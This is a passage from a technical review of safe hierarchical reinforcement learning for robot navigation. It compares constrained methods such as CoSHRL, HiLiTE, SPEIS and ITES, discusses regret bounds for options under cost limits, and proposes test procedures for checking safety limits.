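A robot can still hit something when the planner has checked that every waypoint and every straight line between waypoints is safe, because momentum and limited steering may prevent the robot from following those lines. *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that cannot follow a planned U-turn because the turn is too sharp.

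They tested this with four simulated robots on maps full of hazard zones, ending each run as soon as the robot entered one. One set of controllers used constrained policy optimization (CPO), the safe learning algorithm from the opening section. The experimenters then gave the same controllers waypoints from a planner that avoids the hazards. These are the results on the smallest map, over 100 runs each:

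| Robot | CPO alone: violation rate, reached goal | CPO with waypoints | Waypoints, new controller and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeper | 5%, 75% | 32%, 68% | 1%, 99% |
| Point | 5%, 7% | 21%, 0% | 4%, 96% |
| Car | 19%, 0% | 18%, 22% | 0%, 100% |
| Quadruped | 9%, 0% | 36%, 4% | 5%, 95% |

Adding safe waypoints raised the violation rate of the CPO controllers in 11 of 12 cases across the three map sizes. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the waypoints make the robot visit more places and so meet more hazards. The low violation rates without waypoints are also partly misleading, because three of the four robots rarely or never reached the goal without them.

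The monitor in the last column uses a learned function $V(s)$, which is zero at the robot's current target and should fall at every step towards it. A robot that starts at $V = 0.6$ should then never enter a state where $V$ is higher. The monitor draws a circle that contains all the positions the robot could reach under this rule and picks a target along the route whose circle touches no hazard. In tests, between 97% and 99.7% of sampled steps satisfied the conditions on $V$, so the circle gives strong protection but does not prove that the robot will stay safe.

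The monitor also needs known hazard locations and enough free space. In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024) tested it on a simulated car in narrow corridors. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the car reached the goal in 16% of runs and crashed in 78%. They attribute this to turns in the planned path that the car could not make and to corridors that left only tiny safe circles.

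### CoSHRL: enforcing the limit in the route search

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the limit only at the high level. Their method, CoSHRL, has three stages:

1. The low level learns to reach nearby places in as few steps as possible, ignoring cost. It also learns how many steps each short trip takes and the probability of each possible total cost.
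2. A search grows a tree of waypoints outwards from the start. It adds a waypoint only if the estimated cost of the whole route so far is within the limit, and among such routes it prefers the shortest.
3. The robot follows the finished route to the goal.

Training does not use the limit, so the robot is unprotected during that stage. But an operator can change the limit and search again without retraining. Because the low level estimates full cost distributions, the limit can also apply to CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction of runs.

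Lu and colleagues tested one trained low-level controller in a maze with two hazards, where each step inside a hazard had a cost of 1. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, the robot almost always reached the goal, and it exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs, respectively. Two flat safe learners had success rates near zero. In a second maze, where the robot received only camera images, it succeeded in over 95% of runs. With cost limits of 0, 4 and 8, it exceeded the limit in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs.

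Costs per step were fixed in both mazes, so these excesses come from errors in the cost estimates or from the robot straying off its route. Nothing corrects either problem. If a cost estimate is too low, the search can accept a route that breaks the limit, and the low-level controller follows it regardless of cost.

Limits on tail risk were harder to meet. Lu and colleagues gave each step in a hazard a random cost of 0, 1 or 2 and set a CVaR limit of 10, which caps the average cost of the worst runs. When the search was set to limit the worst 90% of runs, they averaged 8.47, and when it was set to limit the worst half, they averaged 9.20. At the strictest setting, the worst tenth averaged 12.11, 21% over the limit. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarse way the network stores the cost distribution, which cuts off its tail.

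The search also introduces error by combining the legs' cost distributions as if they were independent. Suppose each of two legs has a cost of 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If the legs are independent, the total cost averages 5.5 over the worst tenth of runs. If both legs incur the cost in the same runs, for example on crowded days, that average is 10.

Lu and colleagues prove that, with enough sampled waypoints and exact distance estimates, the search approaches the best route within the cost limit. The theorem seems to need a further condition, because for each waypoint the tree keeps only the shortest route that meets the limit. Suppose the robot can reach a doorway in 10 steps at a cost of 3, or in 14 steps at no cost, and the rest of the journey has a cost of 2. If the limit is 4, the robot can finish the journey within it only by taking the 14-step route. But the tree keeps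 the 10-step route, and then rejects every extension beyond the doorway.

The planner of Feng and colleagues deletes every link between waypoints whose estimated cost is above a threshold. This can remove the only way to the goal, and it does not limit the total cost, since ten links just under the threshold add up to almost ten times that amount. In the later *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, Parimi and Williams (2025) instead drop a route to a waypoint only if another route is at least as short and at least as safe. They also plan for several robots that share one total risk budget. This budget limits the sum of learned risk estimates, so the true risk can exceed it.

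### Backward cost values

Lu and colleagues' search adds up cost from the start of the route. A learned high-level policy needs some other way to account for what the robot has already incurred. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, supply one for flat policies. A backward cost value, written $\overleftarrow{V}^C(s)$, is the expected cost incurred on the way to state $s$. Added to the ordinary cost value, it estimates the total for an episode that passes through $s$, which gives a condition for each state:

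$$\overleftarrow{V}^C(s) + V^C(s) - c(s) \le d.$$

The last term is there because both values include the cost of the present step. If the robot has incurred a cost of 3 on average by the time it reaches the lift, and the expected remaining cost is 2, the total just meets a limit of 5.

The backward value is still an average over past runs. If half the runs reach the lift with a cost of 0 and half with 6, all of them have a backward value of 3. Each then incurs a further cost of 2, so their totals are 2 and 8. A budget that tracked the actual cost, as in the planners described earlier, would distinguish the two cases.

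Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, extend the idea to two levels in a method called HiLiTE. They considered giving the low level a budget with each subgoal, but there would be infinitely many combinations of subgoal and budget to learn, and no obvious way to split the limit. Only the high level therefore enforces it:

$$\overleftarrow{V}_H^C(s) + V_H^C(s) - C(s,g) \le d,$$

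where $C(s,g)$ is the expected cost of the present leg. The low level has no limit and simply tries to reach the subgoal at low cost, with a fixed price on cost. It earns a reward only on arrival. With a distance reward, a robot could do well by approaching the subgoal and then stopping short to save cost.

HiLiTE is meant to enforce the limit during training too, because the condition restricts each choice of subgoal while the policies are still learning. This works only as well as the estimates, which are poor early on. An error in the low level's cost estimate also grows with the length of the journey. If six legs each have a cost of 10 and the low level estimates 5 for each, the estimated total is 30 instead of 60. Pankayaraj and Varakantham also define the high-level values using the cost actually incurred on each leg, which is noisier but avoids this bias, and so seems the better choice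 for a safety limit.

The flat condition must hold in every state, but the published two-level condition averages over the states where the high level chooses. Taken literally, this average gives more weight to episodes with more choices. For example, if half the episodes have one choice and a cost of 50, and the other half have nine choices and a cost of 10, the weighted average is 14, but the average cost per episode is 30.

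The experiments used small grid worlds where each step into a pit had a cost of 10 and the designers placed the subgoals by hand. In a four-room grid with a cost limit of 30, HiLiTE met the limit and earned as much reward as a two-level learner with no safety constraint. The flat backward-value method and a second flat method exceeded the limit. In a second grid, with limits of 60 and 90, the flat methods stayed within the limit but earned much less reward.

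The comparison with the flat backward-value method comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the hierarchy, because both methods use the same kind of limit. But the hierarchical method also had the advantage of hand-placed subgoals. The results are learning curves without final numbers, and the limit for a third task is 20 in the text but 30 in the plot titles.

### SPEIS: subgoals only during training

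SPEIS, a method by Angulo and colleagues, applies the safety limit to the low-level policy. It trains this safe policy with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost critic, alongside a second policy that proposes subgoals roughly halfway to the goal. Training pulls the safe policy's actions for the distant goal towards its actions for the subgoal, which is easier to reach. After training, the designer discards the subgoal policy and the robot runs on the safe policy alone, so the finished controller has no hierarchy.

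Angulo and colleagues tested four robots on small maps with eight hazards. They compared SPEIS with versions that lack the safety term, the subgoals or both. (The versions without subgoals also encourage random exploration, which SPEIS does not.) Each cell gives the success rate and then the collision rate:

| Robot | Neither | Safety term only | Subgoals only | Both (SPEIS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
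| Point | 61.3%, 12.3% | 53.6%, 3.5% | 88.6%, 11.1% | 92.5%, 2.5% |
| Car | 30.1%, 77.6% | 56.2%, 4.1% | 75.8%, 23.9% | 74.8%, 5.1% |
| Quadruped | 8%, 15% | 2%, 10% | 74.1%, 20% | 79.2%, 5.8% |
| Sweeper | 55%, 5% | 47%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

The two parts do different jobs. With subgoals in place, the safety term cut collisions by about three quarters for the three robots that had any, and success barely changed. With the safety term in place, subgoals raised success a great deal, while collisions changed much less. (The first pair of figures for the car must contain an error, because a collision ends the run and the two rates add up to more than 100%.)

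It is harder to tell whether SPEIS met its limit, because the limit and the reported figure measure things too different to compare. The limit was 3 for the discounted number of steps within 0.3 m of an obstacle. The reported figure, 20.7 for the point robot, is the undiscounted number of such steps and covers only successful runs.

The multiplier does not guarantee that the safety limit is met during training, because it is still adjusting. After training, no planner or monitor would catch an error in the cost critic. The robot does seem to have learned some caution, since Angulo and colleagues report that it stops at a safe distance when continuing looks dangerous.

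### ITES: safety terms at both levels

The method of Gorbov and colleagues, ITES, puts safety terms in both levels. It was this method that took a four-legged robot round a C-shaped maze in 88% of trials. It relies on three learned estimates:

- A cost model gives the probability that a nearby place is safe. The high level prefers subgoals with a high probability.
- A high-level cost critic estimates the future cost of choosing a subgoal, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the price on that cost. Without the critic, the high level tended to pick safe places that the low level could not easily reach, such as a spot behind an obstacle.
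- A world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. In training, the low level imagines following its policy for a random number of steps, fewer than $k$, and the cost model rates the place where it ends up.

Gorbov and colleagues' published algorithm uses the world model only during training, although they describe the model as checking actions before the robot carries them out. After training, the robot acts on its policy without any check that blocks unsafe actions.

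The robot has little protection early in training. Training begins with 30,000 random steps to gather data, after which the cost model recognises only 20% to 30% of the dangerous states in the maze. The model needs about 500,000 steps to become reliable. Both levels use the same cost model, so if it misses a hazard, the high level may place a subgoal there and nothing in the cost model will steer the low level away. Only the high-level critic, which learns from costs the robot actually incurs, can correct the error.

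The multiplier also appears to enforce a looser limit than the stated one, because it compares $d$ with the expected cost from the current state onwards and leaves out the cost already incurred. If cost builds up evenly and training samples states from the whole episode, the average future cost is half the total. With a limit of 25, the multiplier would then settle at an episode cost of about 50. Backward cost values would close this gap. The critic also discounts once per subgoal, so it counts a cost on the last leg of a 500-step episode at 79% of its value.

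In practice, costs were well below 50, probably because the cost model's safety terms also have fixed weights. The designers set the high-level weight to 800 for the mazes and 10 for simpler tasks, so this method still involves choosing a penalty size.

In the C-shaped maze, where the cost limit was 25, the method had a mean cost of 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. Gorbov and colleagues say it met the limit consistently across its five training runs. If the spread is the standard deviation across runs, their claim is wrong and at least one run exceeded the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that mean have a standard deviation below 14. If the spread is across test episodes, some episodes exceeded the limit.

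ITES succeeded less often on the harder tasks. It solved a W-shaped maze in 35% of trials, with a mean cost of 183 against a limit of 200. It succeeded at pushing an object with a robot arm in 42% of trials, with a cost of 12.8 against a limit of 25. No flat learner succeeded in more than 5% of trials on either task.

### Which results are comparable

No two of these four methods have results on the same task under the same limit.

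| Method | What has a cost | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL | 1 per step in a hazard (random in one test) | 0 to 10 |
| HiLiTE | 10 per step in a pit or puddle | 20 or 30, 30, 60 and 90 |
| SPEIS | 1 per step within 0.3 m of an obstacle, discounted | 3 |
| ITES | 1 per step in an unsafe zone | 25, 40 and 200 |

Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Gorbov and colleagues built a second two-level learner with the same subgoal method but only a multiplier at the high level. In the C-shaped maze, this learner and a version with no safety terms both succeeded about as often as ITES, but ITES had 42% lower cost violations than the version with the multiplier. The subgoal method therefore accounts for the success rate in that maze, and the learned models account for much of the safety.

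ITES had a smaller advantage over flat learners on short tasks. When a simulated robot was rewarded only for reaching its goal, with a cost limit of 40, ITES earned a reward of 8.64 at a cost of 33.5, while the best flat learner earned 7.64 at a cost of 22.9. Both met the limit, but ITES earned 13% more reward with a higher safety cost.

### Taking safety out of one level

Gorbov and colleagues also removed the safety terms from one level at a time in the C-shaped maze. The high-level terms reduced cost substantially. Adding the low-level term reduced it further and made it less variable, because without that term the robot could violate the safety constraints on its way to a safe subgoal. The paper shows these results only as curves, but the results fit the earlier point about safe waypoints.

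*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a high-level policy that picks subgoals purely for reward. A trajectory optimiser then calculates a smooth path towards the subgoal that keeps at least a set distance from every obstacle, and a low-level controller follows it. If no safe path reaches the subgoal, the optimiser may stop short of it. The high-level policy learns from where the robot actually ends up, so it can learn to avoid subgoals the robot can't reach safely.

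The tasks were to push a box to a target around obstacles, with a cost limit of zero. Across six tasks, the method succeeded in 55% to 88% of trials, with a mean cost of at most 0.48. CPO succeeded less often on every task and incurred costs between 5 and 42. With a real robot arm, the method pushed the box to its target in eight of ten attempts without touching a hazard, while another flat safe learner failed all ten.

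Yang and colleagues then replaced the optimiser with learned safety at one level or the other. Each cell gives reward and then cost:

| Where safety is enforced | Point robot | Car | Freely moving mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimiser | 5.69, 0.00 | 4.57, 0.00 | 4.31, 0.00 |
| Learned low level only | −0.87, 24.16 | 0.18, 6.75 | 14.62, 40.25 |
| Learned subgoal level only | 0.16, 1.41 | 0.15, 5.58 | not tested |

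Learning safety at the low level failed because the low-level policies never reached zero cost, even on short trips in training. The high-level policy could not compensate, since its objective did not include cost. Learning safety at the subgoal level gave lower costs, as it did in the maze, but these robots earned almost no reward, so they may have been safer partly because they achieved so little.

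The optimiser relies on obstacles staying still and on a sensor to locate them. When the experimenters supplied exact obstacle positions, the mass robot's reward rose from 4.31 to 10.00. Planning is also slow, at 0.76 seconds for each new path. During training, the optimiser used a fixed multiplier to save time and encourage exploration, which allowed some violations of the limit.

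## Whether the split saves training data

The subgoal methods reached goals that flat learners rarely reached, but they also had learned models, extra training signals or hand-placed subgoals, so their results do not show how much data the split itself saves. It could save data in at least five ways:

- *Fewer decisions.* With options of 20 steps, a 1,000-step episode has only 50 high-level decisions to get right.
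- *Better exploration.* A robot that steps left or right at random for 400 steps typically ends about 20 steps from where it began. If it keeps to each random direction for 20 steps, it typically ends about 89 steps away.
- *Reuse.* An option for crossing a lobby can serve in other lobbies and other tasks.
- *A smaller state for each level.* The high level may need the robot's position but not its pose, and the low level may need the pose but not the position. With 1,000 positions and 500 poses, a flat learner faces 500,000 combinations, while the two levels face 1,000 and 500.
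- *More frequent updates.* The high level can learn at every step of a 60-step crossing, although those 60 updates are worth less than 60 crossings because they all come from the same one.

### Exploring with ready-made options

Theorists often measure how much data a learner needs by its regret, the total reward it gives up during training compared with always following the best policy. The bounds here grow with the square root of the training time, so halving the bound means that a quarter of the training time is enough to reach a given average regret.

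Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, derived the first regret bound for learning with a fixed set of options. Their learner plans with the most favourable model that fits its data, which leads it to try things it knows little about. They compare it with the same kind of learner using single actions, under three conditions: the options still allow the best policy, there are no more options than actions, and every option has a maximum length. Apart from constants and logarithms, the ratio of the two bounds is then at most about

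$$\frac{D_O\sqrt{S} + \ell_{\max}}{D\sqrt{S}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar{\ell}}}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest option and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average option length. The diameter $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between, and $D_O$ is the same quantity when the robot can use only options. Longer options shrink the last factor, but they can raise $D_O$ because the robot overshoots.

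Fruit and Lazaric tested this on a square grid with one target cell. Each of four options moves the robot in one direction and is equally likely to stop after any number of cells from 1 to $m$. Their formula gives these ratios:

| Longest move $m$ | 20 × 20 grid | 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.66 |
| 25 | not possible | 1.19 |

On the large grid, the best length gives a ratio of 0.64, so the learner needs about 41% as many steps to reach the same average loss. On the small grid, options of up to 7 cells are too long. These figures assume an average length of $(m+1)/2$, which is a rough estimate when $m$ is close to the width of the grid. The regret measured in simulations followed the same pattern, falling at first as $m$ grew and then rising above that of the flat learner. The number of states and choices is the same with and without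 options, so the gain comes entirely from how the robot moves while learning.

If options cannot stop early and always move exactly $m$ cells, the diameter grows by a factor of $1 + m^2$, because the robot may be unable to reach the next cell without waiting for a random restart. The bound is then worse than the flat bound at every option length.

The three conditions can also fail. If the options exclude the best policy, regret keeps growing in proportion to time, however much the robot learns. If an option can revisit a state before it ends, it has no maximum length, and its bound eventually becomes worse than the flat bound. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a weakness of options or of the proof.

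The analysis does not include a safety cost. Adding one would create a second way for the option set to fail. In the earlier example where the short route is the only option, the average safety cost per episode exceeds the limit by 0.28, and more training data would not reduce this excess.

### What it costs to learn the options as well

*A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (Drappo, Restelli and Metelli, 2024) studies episodes of fixed length $T$. With $O$ ready-made options, its regret bound after $K$ episodes is $T\sqrt{SOKn}$, where $n$ is the average number of options the controller runs per episode. The equivalent bound without options is $T\sqrt{SAKT}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. Options therefore help by replacing $A$ with $O$ and $T$ with $n$ under the square root.

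The simple form of the bound holds only after about $T^4S^3On$ episodes. With 100 steps, 100 states, four options and ten decisions per episode, that is $4 \times 10^{15}$ episodes. The formula is therefore useful for seeing which quantities matter, but not for predicting how long training will take.

If the option policies are unknown too, the algorithm of Drappo and colleagues alternates between the levels. It trains the high level with the options frozen, then trains the options with the high level frozen, and doubles the number of episodes each time round. They divide its regret bound by the lower bound for flat learning, the least regret that any flat learner can guarantee on all problems of that size. The ratio is at most

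$$\kappa_L\sqrt{\frac{On}{AT}} + \kappa_H\sqrt{O f^3},$$

where $f$ is the longest option's share of the episode. The coefficients $\kappa_H$ and $\kappa_L$ measure how rarely training visits the states that the best policies need. If the best option chooser reaches some state in half of all episodes and the present one reaches it in 5%, then $\kappa_H$ is at least 10. $\kappa_L$ makes the same comparison for states inside an option.

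For a task with 100 steps, eight actions, four options and ten decisions per episode, the formula gives:

| Longest option | $\kappa_L$, $\kappa_H$ | Regret ratio | Episodes relative to flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 60 steps | 1, 1 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 20 steps | 3, 3 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 20 steps | 1, 40 | 7.38 | 54 |

In the first row, the high-level term is 0.22, which is also the ratio for ready-made options. Learning the options adds 0.18. A single very long option cancels the saving, because learning it is nearly as hard as solving the original problem.

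The last row uses the earlier courtyard example. The best controller crosses the courtyard in every episode, but the cost limit allowed the untrained robot to cross it in at most 2.5% of them, which makes $\kappa_H$ at least 40. The theory of Drappo and colleagues does not cover a safety cost, so this example only suggests that a tight limit can eliminate the saving.

A ratio above 1 does not prove that a flat learner would do better, because the numerator is only an upper bound. A ratio below 1 is limited evidence that the split saves data, because the flat lower bound comes from the hardest problems of a given size, and a flat learner may do much better on problems with the structure that options require.

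Drappo and colleagues state that structure as an assumption that the best policy for each option on its own must also be part of a best policy for the whole task. Driving a taxi between two points satisfies this assumption, because the best route is the same whatever the taxi does next. A cost limit usually breaks it. On the two-leg journey, how often the robot should go fast on leg one depends on how much of the limit must be left for leg two. Using the same penalty per unit of cost on both legs would largely restore the assumption, because the robot could then plan each leg separately.

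### Reusing one option in many places

The algorithm in *Realizable Abstractions* (December 2025), which solves a small CMDP for each option, saves data by reusing options it has already learned. It starts a separate learner for each combination of previous block (such as a room), current block and high-level action. Once a learner finds a good enough option, the algorithm freezes that option.

The paper proves a bound on the number of episodes in which the controller is not yet near-optimal. The bound is proportional to the data that one of these small CMDPs needs, times the number of combinations and some further factors. With 100 rooms and four high-level actions, there are up to 40,000 combinations. If the rooms come in only five types, rooms of the same type can share data and options, which reduces the number to 2,000. In practice the number may be much smaller still, because many combinations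 never matter.

In the paper's analysis, the high level can also plan over a shorter horizon, but only if every option lasts several steps and rewards are sparse. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a flat planner effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. If the robot always spends at least ten steps in each room, the high-level discount factor can fall to about 0.90, which gives a horizon of about ten decisions. A single option that leaves a room after one step, or that earns the maximum reward at every step, forces the factor back to 0.99.

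These results require the designer to supply a high-level model that is optimistic and whose predictions of where the robot goes are achievable. The algorithm can correct rewards that are too high but cannot change the division into blocks. The bound alone does not show that the hierarchy outperforms a flat learner, and the paper leaves a sharper comparison to future work. The bound also does not cover a safety cost. A designer could add a harm limit to each small CMDP, but that would be a standing limit, and the theorem does not bound the total harm over an episode.

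### The missing bound for options under a cost limit

There seems to be no published regret or sample bound for learning with options under a safety limit, though bounds exist for flat learners. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) distinguish two goals in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by a small $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it must stay within the limit, although policies used during training can still exceed it. Both goals allow the final policy to earn up to $\varepsilon$ less reward than the best one.

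The table lists their results beside the bound for ready-made options, which has been converted from regret to episodes and omits logarithms. The example uses the same numbers as before, with a slack of $\zeta = 5$. The slack is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve.

| Learner | Episodes needed | In the example, relative to flat | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
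| Flat | $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | no |
| Ready-made options (Drappo and colleagues) | $SOT^2n/\varepsilon^2$ | 0.05 | no |
| Flat, relaxed (Liu and colleagues) | $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | yes |
| Flat, strict (Liu and colleagues) | $SAT^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 400 | yes |
| Options with a limit | unknown | unknown | yes |

A safety limit therefore adds little to the data requirement if small violations are acceptable, but a lot if they are not. The slack can never be larger than the limit, so a limit of 0.5 would raise the 400 to at least 40,000. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that strict feasibility, which allows no violations, is inherently harder in discounted problems. A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to break the limit, so the learner must estimate cost much more precisely than reward.

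*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives bounds for constrained problems without the split into high-level and low-level policies. It covers tasks without episodes, the setting Fruit and Lazaric use. These bounds assume a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, which a robot learning on the job does not have.

A proof for options in a CMDP is missing a fairly specific step. Drappo and colleagues' proof for ready-made options adapts one for flat learners without a cost limit. Liu and colleagues point out that a step in that flat proof requires the best policy to be at least as good as any other from every state, which isn't true in a CMDP.

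For example, the best plan for the earlier return trip goes fast on the first leg, where speed uses less of the 0.3 limit, and goes fast on the second leg half the time. Its expected gain from the halfway point is 2. Another policy goes slowly on the first leg and fast on the second 75% of the time. It also meets the limit, and its expected gain from halfway is 3, but it gains less over the whole trip.

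Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. With the weight fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which the learner can solve backwards from the end of the episode. They round the weight to a finite grid so that the proof covers only finitely many cases, and they update the estimated transition probabilities only when the visit count for some state-action pair has doubled. Covering ready-made options would require extending this argument to actions of random length. If that works, a natural conjecture is that relaxed feasibility takes $SOT^2n/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, 20 times fewer than flat learning in the example.

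Learning the options at the same time is harder. Drappo and colleagues bound the loss from one level's poor policy by a coefficient times that level's regret, measured while the other level stays fixed. Under a cost limit, there may be no coefficient that makes this bound hold. In the two-leg trap described earlier, each level's policy is the best possible while the other stays fixed, so both levels have zero regret, but together they gain 4 when 5 is possible. A proof would probably have to use one penalty on cost, shared by both levels, instead of a separate constrained problem for each.

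Even a good bound of this kind would allow some harm during training. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that exploring an unknown CMDP without violations requires further assumptions, since a learner cannot otherwise know that an action is unsafe before trying it. Cautious episodes can also offset dangerous ones in the total violation that Liu and colleagues bound.

### What the experiments compare

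The cleanest early comparison, from 2019, has no safety cost. Zhang and Whiteson trained simulated robots using PPO with and without four learned options, running each version ten times. On single tasks, the two versions performed similarly in three of four cases, and options did clearly better in the fourth, a swimming robot. Zhang and Whiteson expected this, because single actions can already express the best policy for one task, so learning options as well may be wasted effort.

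Zhang and Whiteson then trained each learner on one task for a million steps and switched it, without warning, to a related task for another million. After the switch, the version with options clearly beat every other method on three of six task pairs and was among the best on the other three. The flat learner had also trained on the first task, so this advantage does not come from extra pretraining. But they left out pairs where flat PPO learned hardly anything on the second task, so the tests do not cover the cases that were hardest for flat PPO.

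The same experiments give some evidence on how often to update the option chooser. An older method, also run with PPO, updates it only when an option ends. This method matched the per-step method on single tasks but fell behind on three task pairs after the switch. On single tasks, the choice of optimiser mattered more than the split or the update frequency. With a simpler optimiser in place of PPO, Zhang and Whiteson's two-level method did about as well as earlier option methods and much worse than flat PPO.

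The bus depot work gives no direct evidence on whether the split saves training data. Before the constrained scheduler, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Uncertainties Using Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version without a separate cost limit, in which the high level also assigned buses to trips. All three of their learned methods were hierarchical and the other two baselines were solvers, so the study did not compare the split with a non-hierarchical learner.

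| Method | 6 buses: return, episodes until stable | 20 buses: return, episodes until stable |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, basic | −15.64; 16,000 | −49.46; not stable at 30,000 |
| Two levels, improved networks | −15.61; 10,000 | −45.56; 18,000 |
| Learned high level, solver below | −16.76; 7,500 | −49.59; 13,000 |

The improved version gives each bus its own small high-level network and summarises the other buses, which cuts the inputs at the larger depot from 102 to 12. This suggests a compact state and a simpler choice save data within a hierarchy. The third method learned fastest because only its high level had to learn, but its final return was worse than the improved version's. A solver with perfect information scored −15.56 and −45.48.

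Wibault and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of a smaller state from that of a shorter horizon. They gave every method the same recorded data on 11 simulated tasks, so a higher success rate means better use of that data. Two flat learners succeeded in 29% and 32% of trials on average. A two-level method averaged 47% using complete target states as options, which shorten the horizon but keep every detail of the state. Replacing those targets with a learned, more compact description of each option raised the average to 54%.

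The last step fairly tests the compact description because the two methods extract their policies in the same way. The step from flat to two-level is a less controlled comparison because the flat methods differ in other respects. The averages also combine very different results from individual tasks. In a maze for a simulated humanoid, the compact version succeeded in 90% of trials and the flat learners in at most 1%. On a small puzzle, one flat learner succeeded in every trial and no hierarchical method exceeded 85%.

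None of these tasks had a safety cost. Adding one would limit how much each level can leave out of its state. For example, if hazards are in fixed places, a low-level policy whose state omits the robot's position can avoid them only with a sensor that detects them.

### A comparison that would isolate the split

The bus depot would suit a proper test, because a flat policy can also choose an allocation and a charging power every ten minutes. The two learners would need to share the following:

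1. The same optimiser, such as PPO with one Lagrange multiplier, and the same number of tuning trials.
2. The same information and about the same total number of network weights. The flat learner should also have separate small networks for each bus, since these helped the two-level one so much.
3. The same cost signal, cost limit and number of environment steps.
4. The same seasons of test data for every run, with at least ten runs each. The existing depot studies had three, each on different data.

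The main result would be the number of training steps needed for the return to reach a chosen level with the average cost within the limit. The total cost during training also matters, because a learner that needs half the steps but incurs three times the cost per step incurs 1.5 times the total cost.

If the two-level learner wins, further runs can show why, by removing one advantage at a time:

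- Make every option stop after one step. The controller can still learn to repeat a choice, but it no longer explores in long stretches or makes fewer decisions.
- Update the high level only when an option ends.
- Give both levels the full state.
- On a second task, train the options again from scratch.

A comparison of training steps has to include all the data used to learn the options. Suppose pretraining a set of options takes 2 million steps, and learning to choose among them takes 0.5 million for each task. A flat learner needs 2 million steps for its first task and, if it starts from its earlier weights, 1 million for each later one. After one task, the hierarchy has used 2.5 million steps and the flat learner 2 million. Both have used 3 million after the second task, and the hierarchy's total is lower from the third onward. Leaving out the pretraining would make it seem that the hierarchy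 needs only a quarter of the flat learner's data on the first task.

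## Checking that the limit is met and finding what went wrong

Costs measured during training come from policies that were still changing, so the finished controller needs its own test. Both levels have to run together over whole episodes, so that each option starts where the previous one left the robot, as it will in use, rather than where the tester puts it.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze both policies. Switch on any safety filter, and select options and actions exactly as the controller will in service.
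2. Start each episode from fresh conditions that played no part in training or tuning.
3. At every step, record the cost, the active option, how long it has been running, which option came before it, and whether the filter changed the action.
4. Add up the cost of every step in the episode, with the same discounting as the limit $d$.
5. Report the average with its standard error, the violation rate, and the cost of the worst episodes.

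Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.3 per round. Over 1,000 test rounds its cost averages 0.42, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is about 0.03, so chance does not explain the excess. The records show which options were running when the cost arose:

| Option | Runs per round | Cost per run | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lobby | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Ride the lift | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
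| Follow a corridor | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Splitting the lobby cost by time step shows that 0.20 of the 0.24 comes after the 30th step, in crossings slowed by a crowd. Splitting the corridor cost by what came before shows 0.01 per run after another corridor but 0.07 after the lift, perhaps because people are waiting at the lift doors. The lobby option needs a way to stop early, and the corridor option needs training on runs that start at the lift doors.

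The option that is running when a cost occurs may not be the one that caused it. At the bus depot, for example, a shortfall appears on the road, after the allocation that caused it has ended. In a simulator, the tester can return to an earlier switch, try a different option and see whether the later cost disappears. Rare switches need to be tested deliberately, because a switch that occurs in 1% of rounds appears only about ten times in 1,000 rounds.

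### Measures that disagree

These three invented policies have a limit of 25 on expected cost:

| Cost per episode | Expected cost | Episodes with any cost | Episodes over 25 | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| 400 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 20 | 5% | 5% | 400 |
| 1,000 in 4% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 40 | 4% | 4% | 1,000 |

The third policy has a lower violation rate than the second but is the only one that doesn't meet the limit. The first policy's violation rate is 100% if any cost counts as a violation, as at the bus depot, and 0% if only episodes over the limit count, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026). *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports zero violations for most of training, but its curves show average cost, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit.

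Real policies can also have similar mean costs but very different costs in their worst episodes. On the navigation task from the opening section, Tetteh and Fleming measured mean costs of 48 and 55 for two algorithms with learned multipliers. Over the worst tenth of episodes, the means were 116 and 229.

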